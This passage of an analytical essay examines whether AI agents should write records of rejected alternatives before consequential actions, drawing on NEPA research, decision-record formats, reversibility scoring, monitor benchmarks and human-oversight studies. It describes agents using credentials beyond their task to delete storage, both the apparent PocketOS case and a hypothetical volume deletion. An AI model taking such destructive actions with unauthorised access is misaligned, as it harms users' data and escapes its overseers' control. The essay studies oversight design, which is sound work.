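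Court outcomes also depended on who was president and who was judging. Adelman and Glicksman (2018) found in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* that challengers in the lower federal courts were 2.8 times more likely to win under President George W. Bush than under President Obama, and almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president. Winning in court is therefore a weak measure of how good an analysis was.

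The critics are plainly right about length. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements in the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages. The median draft in the California sample was more than thirty times as long. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) attributes the excess to agencies' fear of lawsuits, although courts have held that clarity and sound analysis matter more than volume. Agencies therefore write much of the text for judges who may never read it, which makes the statements harder to use for the officials who are supposed to read them.

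Delay is harder to assess, because the two sides count different things. Hudson (2023), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, who argues against repealing or rewriting the law, gathers the main figures. Across the government, full impact statements between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5. At the Forest Service, where most reviews use one of the shorter procedures, the median for all reviews was 131 days. The figures for lawsuits vary even more:

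| What the researchers counted | Share that led to a lawsuit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions across the government, 2001–2013 | about 0.2% | Hudson |
| Forest Service impact statements, 2005–2018 | 12% | Hudson |
| Large energy and transport projects with a full statement, 2010–2018 | 28% | Bennon and Wilson |
| Solar projects within that group | nearly two-thirds | Bennon and Wilson |

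These numbers are compatible because the first includes tens of thousands of routine decisions that hardly anyone would challenge. Adelman and Glicksman defend the law by noting that challengers file fewer than 100 NEPA suits a year, but about half of those concern full impact statements, and agencies now complete fewer than 200 of these a year. That is very roughly one suit for every four statements, close to the rate critics cite. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours faster permits, accepts the defenders' data and says the data mostly support reform.

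The higher figures are the relevant ones for a rule about consequential actions, because they describe the cases the rule would cover, but they don't show how much of the delay NEPA itself causes. As Hudson argues, large projects usually need permits under several other laws, and people often blame NEPA for the time agencies spend on those permits.

Hurrying does not always save time either. Three of the sixteen land-use plans needed a supplement to repair a defect in the draft. Those three had reached the draft stage 31% faster than the rest but took about a year longer in total. The Bureau's draft for Price, Utah, left out four areas that might deserve protection, and public comments gave the Bureau further reason to consider them. Three plans are very few to generalise from, but in Price, outsiders did add to an analysis that the agency had thought was finished.

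### Regulatory assessments

For decades, US agencies that write major regulations have had to assess alternatives, and researchers have counted how often they did. *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Hahn, Burnett and colleagues, 2000) scored the analyses for 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from mid-1996 to mid-1999. Agencies discussed no alternatives for 27% of the rules and quantified the costs and benefits of alternatives for only 31%.

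Even with a presidential order in force, more than a quarter of these analyses omitted the step entirely. This may be because nobody can sue to enforce the order, though the study doesn't test this. The sample is also old, and checklist scoring can show that an agency compared three options, but not whether the comparison affected the rule.

### Why timing matters

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychology experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. In a typical experiment, researchers ask people for a judgement and tell some of them that they will have to explain it to somebody. The results help to explain why a duty to give reasons works in some settings and fails in others.

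People who have to explain a decision tend to drift towards their audience's view if they know what it is. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments in favour of what they did. They are more likely to consider several sides and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Lerner and Tetlock add that it helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached the judgement than in which answer they gave.

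Even then, accountability can backfire. People who expect to defend a judgement sometimes give weight to irrelevant details, apparently because including a fact is easier to justify than leaving it out. Impact statements that run to 2,000 pages may reflect the same pattern.

Much of the record on NEPA fits these findings. A project team that discovers a wetland before it has fixed the design is still forming its view, whereas an agency that writes up alternatives after a company has picked its site, as happened with the cargo hub in Toledo, is defending a commitment. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments mostly involved individuals making small judgements in a laboratory, and an agency is a large organisation with lawyers. Applying the findings to AI agents is a further leap, because the people in these experiments presumably cared about looking foolish, and there is no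 reason to assume that a language model responds to an audience in the same way.

### When software drafts the statement

Federal agencies have begun piloting AI to prepare impact statements. Saren notes that shorter deadlines and page limits push agencies towards such tools, and warns that a statement may fail in court if nobody can trace the reasons behind it. She recommends systems that outsiders can audit, with people overseeing the critical stages. Her concern is mainly legal, and she offers no data on whether AI drafts are better or worse than human ones.

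If Gerrard is right that the benefit goes mostly to the people who write the document, an agency that hands the writing to a model could end up with a better statement and a worse project, because its engineers would no longer spend months finding out what is wrong with their site. The agency could prevent this by having the model raise problems with the design team early on, which is a different use from having it write the final text.

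AI also makes it easy to add alternatives. The oil and gas study linked a broader range of alternatives to larger reductions in harm, but at that time each extra one required weeks of work, which was some evidence that the agency took it seriously. A model can write up ten more in an afternoon, so there is no reason to expect the same relationship to hold.

Measuring boilerplate will become harder too. Alignment software detects passages that match closely, but a language model can reword a standard paragraph each time. A repeat of the 2022 study could therefore find very little reuse even in documents that contain nothing specific to the project.

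### When the duty made a difference

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), one of the earliest studies of NEPA's influence, examined how the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service responded to the law. According to Mandelker, who considers it the most careful work on the subject, Taylor found a moderately positive effect, as most later studies have, and attributed success or failure to conditions inside and around each agency.

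Whether the reviews improved decisions depended a lot on whether the agency's own environmental analysts had enough independence and influence for their colleagues to take notice. It also depended on whether internal and external pressure reinforced each other. An analyst who warns that a dam will ruin a river is easier to overrule if no one outside the agency will hear of it. A campaign group that could sue may not know where the weak points are unless an analyst has put them on paper.

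The evidence suggests that projects changed most when the analysis started before the design was fixed and included options someone might really have chosen, and when people other than the sponsor could find mistakes and make the agency address them. Where the sponsor had already settled on a plan, or nobody could enforce the duty, the agency could comply on paper without changing the project.

Software can reproduce the timing of the reviews and the power to refuse, but an independent analyst is harder to reproduce. The model that proposes an AI agent's action usually also writes the justification for it, so any independence has to come from the reviewer.

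## What should the record contain, and which actions should require one?

Software teams already write something like an alternatives record when they choose, say, a database for a new product. They call it an architecture decision record, a term Michael Nygard introduced in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He had in mind a developer who joins a project late, finds a puzzling choice, and can only accept or change it without knowing the reason for it. His record is one or two pages long and has a title, the context, the decision, its status, and its good and bad consequences. A team that later changes its mind keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

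Nygard's format has no field for the options a team rejected, but later practice has added one. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons. It also suggests noting how confident the team is and which changes should make it reconsider.

The extra fields take effort to fill in. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, had 33 software engineering students document two decisions, one in Nygard's format and one in MADR, a template that compares options. Nygard's format scored higher, with a median of about 0.8 against 0.7. The score combined how easily students recognised the main fields, how fast they finished and whether they would recommend the template. It measured convenience for the writer and is weak evidence of whether a later reader could find a mistake. Several students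 thought MADR was better for explaining the reasons for a decision.

An AI agent can fill in a long template in seconds, so the writer's effort matters much less, but the reviewer still has to read the result.

### Two designs for agents

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a convention called ORRCF, after its five fields: options, recommendation, rationale, confidence and falsifier (Lumbroso's term for the reversal condition). Lumbroso presents ORRCF as a descendant of Nygard's format.

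*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) starts from access control instead. Existing systems check whether an agent may take an action, and Sato wants the agent to declare why it is taking it as well. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not an adopted standard, and this version expires on 10 December 2026. It cites no architecture decision records, so any resemblance to them probably arose independently, from work on the same problem.

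| What the record states | ORRCF | Intent Declaration Primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No separate field | Up to 500 characters |
| Options considered | Required | No field |
| Choice | A recommendation and who made it | The requested action |
| Reason | Why the choice beats the other options | A type from a set list, plus up to 1,000 characters |
| Confidence | A level, with reasons for it | A number from 0 to 1 |
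| Reversal condition | Required | No field |
| Authority to act | No field | The authorisation and the object it covers |
| Need for a person's judgement | No field | None, recommended or required |

Sato says current systems fail to capture, among other things, why an agent preferred an action to its alternatives. The declaration still has no dedicated field for those alternatives. They appear only when the system refuses a request and sends the agent a list of actions it may take instead. A company could record rejected options in an optional free-form field, but the system would store them without interpreting them.

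Lumbroso argues for two fields that Sato omits, the list of options and the condition that would change the choice. A reason for preferring one option to another implies what would defeat that preference. If the record doesn't state such a condition and a reader can't infer one from the rationale, the reader can't tell a decision from an approval that would have been given whatever the facts were. The condition also depends on the list of options, because "this would change my choice" means little unless the reader knows what the choice would change to.

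His example concerns how users of a mobile app stay logged in. Option A gives the app short-lived access passes that it renews automatically, option B uses long-lived passes, and option C makes the server check a stored session at every request. In the record, A is recommended because it is the usual method for mobile apps, and B is rejected because a thief could do more with a stolen pass. C would be the better choice if a security review required the company to be able to cut a user off at the next request. Anyone can check that condition with the security team.

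An earlier version of the same record justified the choice by how often users would have to log in again. Options A and C both allowed seven days, so this could not be a reason to prefer one over the other. Lumbroso also gives an example of a badly written last field, where the falsifier is that a mistake would require a week of migration work. That describes the effort of reversing the choice but not what should prompt anyone to reverse it. He found the same error in his own records.

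Lumbroso gives one public case in which a stated reason led to a correction. He maintains a tool that frees disk space for automated software builds, and a draft record recommended turning one of its options off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and left the mistake visible in the record. He does not claim that the format led the collaborator to find the mistake, and a single case from his own project couldn't show that.

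*Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that architecture decision records and similar formats have no place for the authority that settled a question or for a way to challenge the result. Sato's declaration fills the first gap by naming the authorisation the agent is using, and the system rejects the request if that authorisation covers a different object. This check might have mattered more at PocketOS than anything the agent could have written, because the key there allowed far more than Crane intended.

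*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes a set of fields for the message that accompanies each change to a program's code, including rejected alternatives with reasons, how reversible the change is, and what the author did not test. The last field is worth including in an agent's record because it shows the reviewer where to look first. Stetsenko has so far only outlined a trial, and Lumbroso calls his work a position paper, so the case for any particular field rests on argument and examples.

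### Why the record has to come first

In Sato's design, the agent sends its declaration in the same request as the action. A request without a declaration fails. A separate enforcement component checks that the declaration is complete, signs it and adds it to a log that accepts new entries but no edits. The component then decides whether policy allows the action, and the action can run only after that decision. The declaration stays in the log even if policy forbids the action.

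The agent itself must not be able to write to the log. Sato defines three levels of protection. At the lowest level, the enforcement component is a library inside the agent's program. At the middle level, it runs as a separate process with a signing key that the agent can't reach. At the highest level, it runs in specially protected hardware. The lowest level seems unsuitable for consequential actions, given how the PocketOS agent got its key.

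This procedure proves that the text existed before the action, so neither the outcome nor an angry user's questions can have influenced it. Sato acknowledges, in a section headed "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", that this does not prove the text is true. After the action, the enforcement component checks only whether the name of the action matches the one the agent declared. An agent that declares it will delete a volume "because it holds only test data" passes this check if it deletes the volume, even if the volume held other data.

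An agent may also settle on an action before it writes the record, even if the record comes before the action itself. The model may have been heading towards deletion for several steps by the time the harness requests options. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who have already committed themselves tend to look for supporting arguments, and a model might do something similar, though for different reasons. The harness could request the options before the agent proposes any action, which would at least put the comparison earlier in the text that the model works from. ORRCF helps a little because it puts the options before the recommendation.

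Recorded reasons give stronger assurance when a fixed rule makes the choice. *Brain API* (2026) describes software that ranks the possible ways to serve a request, picks the highest-ranked one that policy allows, and records why it rejected each of the others. An auditor can recompute the choice from that record alone. The record was enough to answer all six of the designers' audit questions, while an ordinary log of approvals and refusals was enough to answer only two. When a language model chooses, its rationale is itself generated text, and an auditor has no fixed rule to rerun.

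Writing the record afterwards from a transcript brings a different risk, because the record may report a rejection that never happened. *GADR* (2026) used AI to extract architecture decision records from five meetings of human developers. The results covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior developers had identified. But the software sometimes recorded tentative talk as a settled decision, and in one case this led it to list a cloud service as a rejected alternative. A model that summarises an agent's reasoning trace could make the same mistake.

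### A hypothetical storage volume

The following case is hypothetical. A user asks an agent to get tonight's tests running in a staging environment. The tests fail because the password for their database no longer works. The database sits on a storage volume, and the agent has a token that can copy, create and delete volumes. It could delete the volume and start with an empty one, request new credentials from the team that runs the platform, work on a copy, or stop and ask the user. Suppose it writes this:

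> Options: (A) delete the volume and create a new one; (B) request new credentials; (C) work on a copy; (D) stop and ask.
>
> Recommendation: A.
>
> Rationale: A is the most efficient way to resolve the error. B and D would cause delay. C adds unnecessary complexity.
>
> Confidence: high.
>
> Falsifier: if this is wrong, restoring the volume would take about a day.

Every field has an entry and the list of options is good, so software that checked only the form would accept this record. But a reviewer learns very little from it, because it doesn't identify the volume, describe its contents or give the length of the delay. Options B, C and D might as well be straw options, since nothing in the record suggests that the agent would ever have chosen them. The falsifier entry names a drawback instead, the same mistake as in Lumbroso's example. An attentive reviewer might notice that "about a day"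 assumes a backup exists and ask whether anyone has checked.

A better record could recommend the same action:

> Goal, copied from the user's request: get tonight's staging tests running.
>
> Options: (A) Delete volume 17 and create an empty one. This takes a minute and destroys whatever is on it. (B) Request new credentials from the platform team. This keeps the data but probably misses tonight's run, because the team starts at 9 a.m. (C) Copy the volume and reset the password on the copy. This keeps the data and delays the tests by about 40 minutes. (D) Stop and ask the user. This keeps the data, but if nobody answers, the tests wait until tomorrow night.
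>
> Recommendation: A.
>
> Rationale: A and C both let the tests run tonight, but A is faster. The setup script loads fresh test data, so I expect nobody needs what is on the volume.
>
> Confidence: medium. I have read the setup script. I have not checked which services use the volume or whether a backup exists.
>
> Authority: the token comes from a file belonging to another project. The user's request does not mention deleting storage.
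>
> Falsifier: if anything other than the staging tests uses the volume, C is the better choice.

A reviewer should refuse this deletion too, and can now see why without knowing much about the system. Deleting the volume would save 40 minutes over working on a copy, but it could destroy data the agent hasn't looked at. In the poor record, the agent dismissed the copy as complex, which obscured that tradeoff. The reviewer could also look up which services use the volume, and follow the falsifier if production is one of them. The source of the token is a reason to stop regardless of what the lookup shows.

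The harness copied the goal from the user's request, so the agent could not narrow it. In Sato's format, the agent writes the goal.

The better record still omits any option the agent never thought of. The company's password store might already contain a working password, and a reviewer who didn't know about the store wouldn't notice the omission. The 40 minutes is the agent's own estimate. The claim about the setup script could be wrong, though the reviewer can check it by reading the script. Checking the facts can't show whether the script influenced the agent's choice. Lumbroso proposes testing this by rerunning the model on an altered task.

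### Deciding which actions count

Sato requires a declaration for every action. This avoids having to choose which actions need one, and it may be tolerable for a short statement of purpose that mostly goes into a log. But requiring a comparison of four options before the agent opens any file would overwhelm the reviewer and encourage boilerplate. Sato's draft partly addresses this by allowing a thin version that omits the goal and the reason, but an operator can refuse the thin version for chosen kinds of action. An operator who does so is again deciding which actions need a fuller record.

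The simplest rule is a fixed list, set by the operator in advance, of actions that need a record, such as deleting storage, sending money and emailing outsiders. The agent can't avoid the requirement by arguing that an action is safe, and the harness can enforce it without interpreting the task. But a list identifies actions by name, and harm depends on what they do. If an agent has a general command line, "run a command" covers both listing a folder and erasing it. Requiring a record for every command is too broad, but a list of particular commands will miss other ways to do the same damage, such as overwriting a file with an empty one. It will also require a record for deleting a temporary file the agent created a minute earlier.

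Another option is to require a record based on how hard an action is to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into classes, from those that change nothing in the outside world to those that nobody can reasonably reverse. The classes depend on the agent's tools, so the operator can assign them before a task begins, but they have to match how the tools work in a particular system. For instance, a class assigned to Railway's delete command in April would have been out of date once Railway added its deletion delay.

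*POLAR* (2026) also takes account of the current situation. Its baseline is a model that reads a proposed tool call and labels it "reversible" or "irreversible". POLAR instead uses notes on how other tools can undo each tool's effects, and scores each way of undoing an action between 0 and 1. If one tool exactly reverses another, the score is *w*, the weight attached to the note. If it only compensates, as a refund with a fee does, the score is *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight of the loss, so a *w* of 1 and an *l* of 0.1 give 0.9. If the undo works only within some limit, the score is *w* while the limit holds and 0 afterwards. Actions that permanently use something up or cause an effect outside the system score 0.

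A harness could require a record whenever the score fell below a threshold. The result depends on the quality of the notes, which somebody has to write and keep current. A person who doesn't know what a tool can do will describe it wrongly, and Crane didn't know what his key could do.

The agent's own judgement can draw on more context than any list, and Sato's draft uses it. In each declaration, the agent states whether a person's judgement is unnecessary, recommended or required. If it answers "required", the system must hold the action for a person even when policy would have allowed it. But an agent that misreads its situation won't know that it needs help, as PocketOS suggests. One of Sato's sample policies similarly lets an agent close a booking alone if it reports confidence of at least 0.8, but nobody verifies that number.

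The agent's judgement does no such harm when it is only an extra trigger. Under Sato's rules, an agent that answers "unnecessary" still faces the ordinary policy check, so its judgement can add pauses but not remove them.

### Can a second model pick out the decisions?

A second model could monitor the agent's work and flag whatever needs a record. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on a closely related task using their benchmark, AgentMonBench. The benchmark covers only software engineering and does not involve records of rejected alternatives. It also counts a decision, such as switching to a different measure of accuracy, as consequential if it affects the user's goals or how the user should interpret the results, even if it would be easy to undo.

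The most relevant part consists of 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. For example, an agent's cleanup might threaten saved data that the user had asked to keep. The monitoring model receives the transcript up to the objection and must identify the decision the user should check, citing one or two passages as evidence. Its instructions include the fact that every session contains such a decision, which makes the task easier than real monitoring.

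The models still did poorly. Their answers scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on average for matching the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The researchers then arranged each transcript into a graph that grouped requests with the actions and responses that followed. This helped most of the models somewhat, and the best one then found correct evidence in 61% of sessions.

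Across three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Sun and colleagues examined these three models' failures with the graph and found that the model had received the relevant part of the session every time, so giving a monitor a fuller log would not have been enough. A record that stated the choice and its alternatives might make the decision easier to recognise, but the benchmark can't show whether it would.

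In a separate test, three models had to say whether each of 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising, and half of the sessions did.

| Model and input | Flagged when a check was warranted | Flagged when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, transcript | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, transcript | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, transcript | 46% | 36% |
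| GLM-5.3, graph | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all the sessions that needed a check, but only because it flagged nearly every session. GLM-5.3 with the graph separated the two groups best, but it missed almost half of the sessions that needed a check. Its false alarms would also be more of a burden in ordinary use, where such sessions are presumably rarer. If 50 sessions in 1,000 needed a check, it would correctly flag 27 and falsely flag 152 at these rates. The percentages are rough because each group had only 50 sessions, and newer models may well do better.

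A monitor this unreliable can't replace a fixed list of actions that require a record. It could supplement the list, as long as the agent still had to write a record for every listed action, whether or not the monitor flagged it.

### Harm from many small steps

All of these rules can fail when operators apply them to one action at a time. Suppose an operator requires a record for any payment above $100. An agent that makes fifty payments of $90 spends $4,500 without writing one. It may not be trying to evade the rule, since the invoices may come in that size. The steps can also be of different kinds. The PocketOS agent could not have made the deletion without first reading the file containing the key, but a rule based on reversibility would not have required a record for that step because reading the file changed nothing.

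Adding up the effects helps with the payments. POLAR examines a whole sequence of actions and reports whether any step rules out recovery and how much loss has accumulated, so an operator could set a limit on the total. A cruder method is to count tool calls or time. Sun and colleagues built a review system for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that can start a review of the results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. In five tasks based on real failures, Codex told the user about the main problem only when the system was on, though the researchers ran each task only once with the system and once without it.

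Neither method deals well with the key. Reading a file adds nothing to a running total of losses, and it counts as only one more tool call. To catch it, the operator would have to list gaining new access as a consequential action, so that the agent had to write a record before first using a credential it wasn't given for the task.

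## Do reviewers catch more errors when they see the rejected options?

A reviewer can read an agent's complete record of alternatives and still approve a mistake. The closest experiment to testing whether seeing alternatives helps reviewers catch errors used exam-style questions instead of agent actions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and measured whether they then answered more accurately.

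### Two answers with reasons

The questions covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times and rated its own confidence. Xu and colleagues then selected the questions on which it was least confident, because human help should matter most there, and reported results for 122 of them. Forty-six online workers saw the two suggested answers before giving their own. Other workers had answered the same questions without suggestions.

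Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% that the model achieved alone. Most of the gain came on questions that the model had got right:

| | No suggestions | Two suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not statistically significant |

The questions the model got wrong matter more here, because reviewers are there to catch its mistakes. On those questions, the effect of showing two answers could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13, so it's unclear whether two answers help people catch errors. The workers weren't very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

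The design also limits what the result implies for records. Nobody saw only one answer with an explanation, so the experiment compares two explained answers with none and can't isolate the effect of adding the second. The model also argued for both answers, whereas an agent writing a record argues for one option and against the rest. Such a record probably sways readers more towards the recommended option, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

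The order of the answers seems to have mattered. On 20 of the 191 low-confidence questions in the full set, the assisted majority answered wrongly even though one suggestion was correct. In the logic puzzles and science questions among these 20, the correct answer was often the second suggestion, and Xu and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the first. A rejected option is at a greater disadvantage than a second suggestion because the agent has already explained what is wrong with it. An operator could shuffle the options and withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has looked at all of them.

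On another 15 questions, neither suggestion was correct, and the majority answer was wrong with the suggestions but right without them. Some of these questions were tedious, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, and people seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion instead of doing the work. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier. With a long story, for example, readers could use a suggested answer to work out which passage to look for.

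Xu and colleagues also tried having the model break each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, and pass the rest to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned this into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. The method got every deception question in the test wrong, although there were only a few. An agent's list of ways to deal with a faulty storage volume could fail in the same way. It might be complete and well argued but leave out whether the agent should be using that key.

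### Why studies of explanations disagree

Before anyone reviewed agents, researchers tested whether explanations reduce overreliance (accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong). Their results vary widely.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, first released in 2022, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route quick to check, but they made little difference when the maze was easy.

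Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. People who read a one-sided explanation from the model tended to believe it even when it was wrong. This overreliance fell when the model gave arguments both for and against a claim, but people still did not do significantly better than with search results.

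*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2025) tested explanations of the form "why this rather than that?" on 628 people who had to recommend exercises. A separate model predicted which option a typical person would pick, and the explanation covered only how the AI's choice differed from that option. People who saw these explanations became better at making such decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary one-sided ones, and they were no less accurate with the AI's help. Contrasting the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to teach people less, but that difference was only marginally significant.

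These results are easier to reconcile if we compare how much work each explanation saves. Following a marked route through a hard maze is far easier than solving the maze, so the route is almost enough to show whether the answer is right. Arguments for and against a factual claim give people something to weigh, but people still have to find out which facts are true. Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit in what people learned, which is of limited use to a reviewer who has to decide now whether one deletion is right.

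For an agent's record, this favours reasons that a reviewer can look up. A reviewer can confirm or refute "only the staging tests use volume 17" in a minute, but has no way to check "working on a copy adds complexity". It also matters which alternatives the agent lists. Buçinca and colleagues picked the alternative that the reader was likely to have in mind, whereas an agent lists whatever it happened to consider. A reviewer who wonders why the agent didn't ask for a new password won't find the answer in a comparison between deleting the volume and copying it.

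Another approach makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues report that earlier experiments of this kind significantly reduced overreliance, but participants disliked the procedure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers write down a view before seeing an agent's recommendation, or choose among several options instead of accepting or refusing one. It is a position paper and does not test either idea on people who supervise agents.

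### People who check an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer, because the mistake can be in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company.

The study began with the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps along with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure.

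The researchers then mocked up three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants judged wrong results correctly only 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed between the displays. But people who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

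That list of assumptions is the closest thing in these studies to a record of rejected alternatives, because each assumption implies another path the agent could have taken. One participant liked it for that reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore built a fuller version that linked each item to its evidence, and compared it with the original interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong results.

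Participants judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. They also spotted errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 under the old interface. These estimates are very uncertain with so few people, but the higher confidence fits the concern that a tidy record makes wrong answers more convincing. The new interface also put a green tick beside any requirement the agent had logged as met, whether or not the agent had met it.

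The researchers leave it to future work to show users an agent's dead ends and the paths it didn't take. There was some demand for this in the initial study, where four participants wanted to propose a different action when the agent asked for approval but could only accept or refuse. A record of rejected alternatives could supply other actions, provided the reviewer can select one.

Coding agents allow a cleaner test because researchers can plant the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short Python tasks to 36 people who knew Python. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions told participants that code could pass those checks and still be wrong. Participants left the defect unresolved in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4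 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain this. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised the defect. One defect made the program ignore refunds on a member's bill. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but participants had to think of trying that.

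A good reversal condition might help the reviewer decide what to test in the 23 generic cases. But the agent writes the condition, and an agent that omitted refunds from the code will probably omit them from the record too. The reviewer's own knowledge still matters a lot. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

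People check even less outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, held in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Several put effort into the agent's plan at the start and later treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done, so they reviewed the plan and skipped much of the code. One developer thought that agents were wrong about their own reasons roughly 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

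These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and the tools have improved a lot since. Still, a record could encourage the same habit. A reviewer might check that the argument is coherent and approve it without comparing it with the action. The harness can help a little by running only the exact action that the record names, but it can't verify that the displayed reasons are true.

### Approval fatigue

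The people in these experiments knew they were being studied. In ordinary work, a developer may see the same kind of prompt dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate is by itself weak evidence that users miss errors, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

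Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse as the session went on.

People got much worse with repetition, but fatigue can't explain why they missed about five in six dangerous commands at the start. Perhaps a command is hard to judge on its own, or perhaps people start out expecting commands to be safe. A record of the rejected options might help with the first problem, but no experiment here measured how much.

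Attention can fade within a handful of tasks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involve only six people, so this result is suggestive at most.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. Another explanation, which doesn't assume careful reading, is that a plan is a draft and people often send it back to add something, whereas a command is usually a small step in work they have already agreed to. On either explanation, a record that appears before a few consequential actions would be more like a plan than a prompt. If the harness attached one to every command, reviewers would have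 more text to skip before approving it.

Anthropic has drawn a different conclusion from its data and made automatic review the default for most of its individual and team subscriptions. It reports that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, though it is describing its own product. For many actions, then, another model may well read the record of rejected alternatives, rather than a person.

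### AI reviewers

Fatigue doesn't affect an AI reviewer, but it can still intervene at the wrong moment or choose the wrong remedy. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured both problems in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, an AI supervisor saw everything the agent had done so far and the action it was about to take. The supervisor could approve the action or, once per run, replace it with another. It did not know how the run would end. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

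To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action, replaced the action, and ran the agent from there five times. They also ran it five times with the original action, because an agent sometimes recovers without help. The score is the difference between the two success rates. In one case about a late delivery, most of the models that diagnosed the failure afterwards proposed replacing an email to the customer. The agent succeeded in all five runs with the best replacements and in one of five with its original email, so the score was 80 percentage points.

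| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Average effect on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
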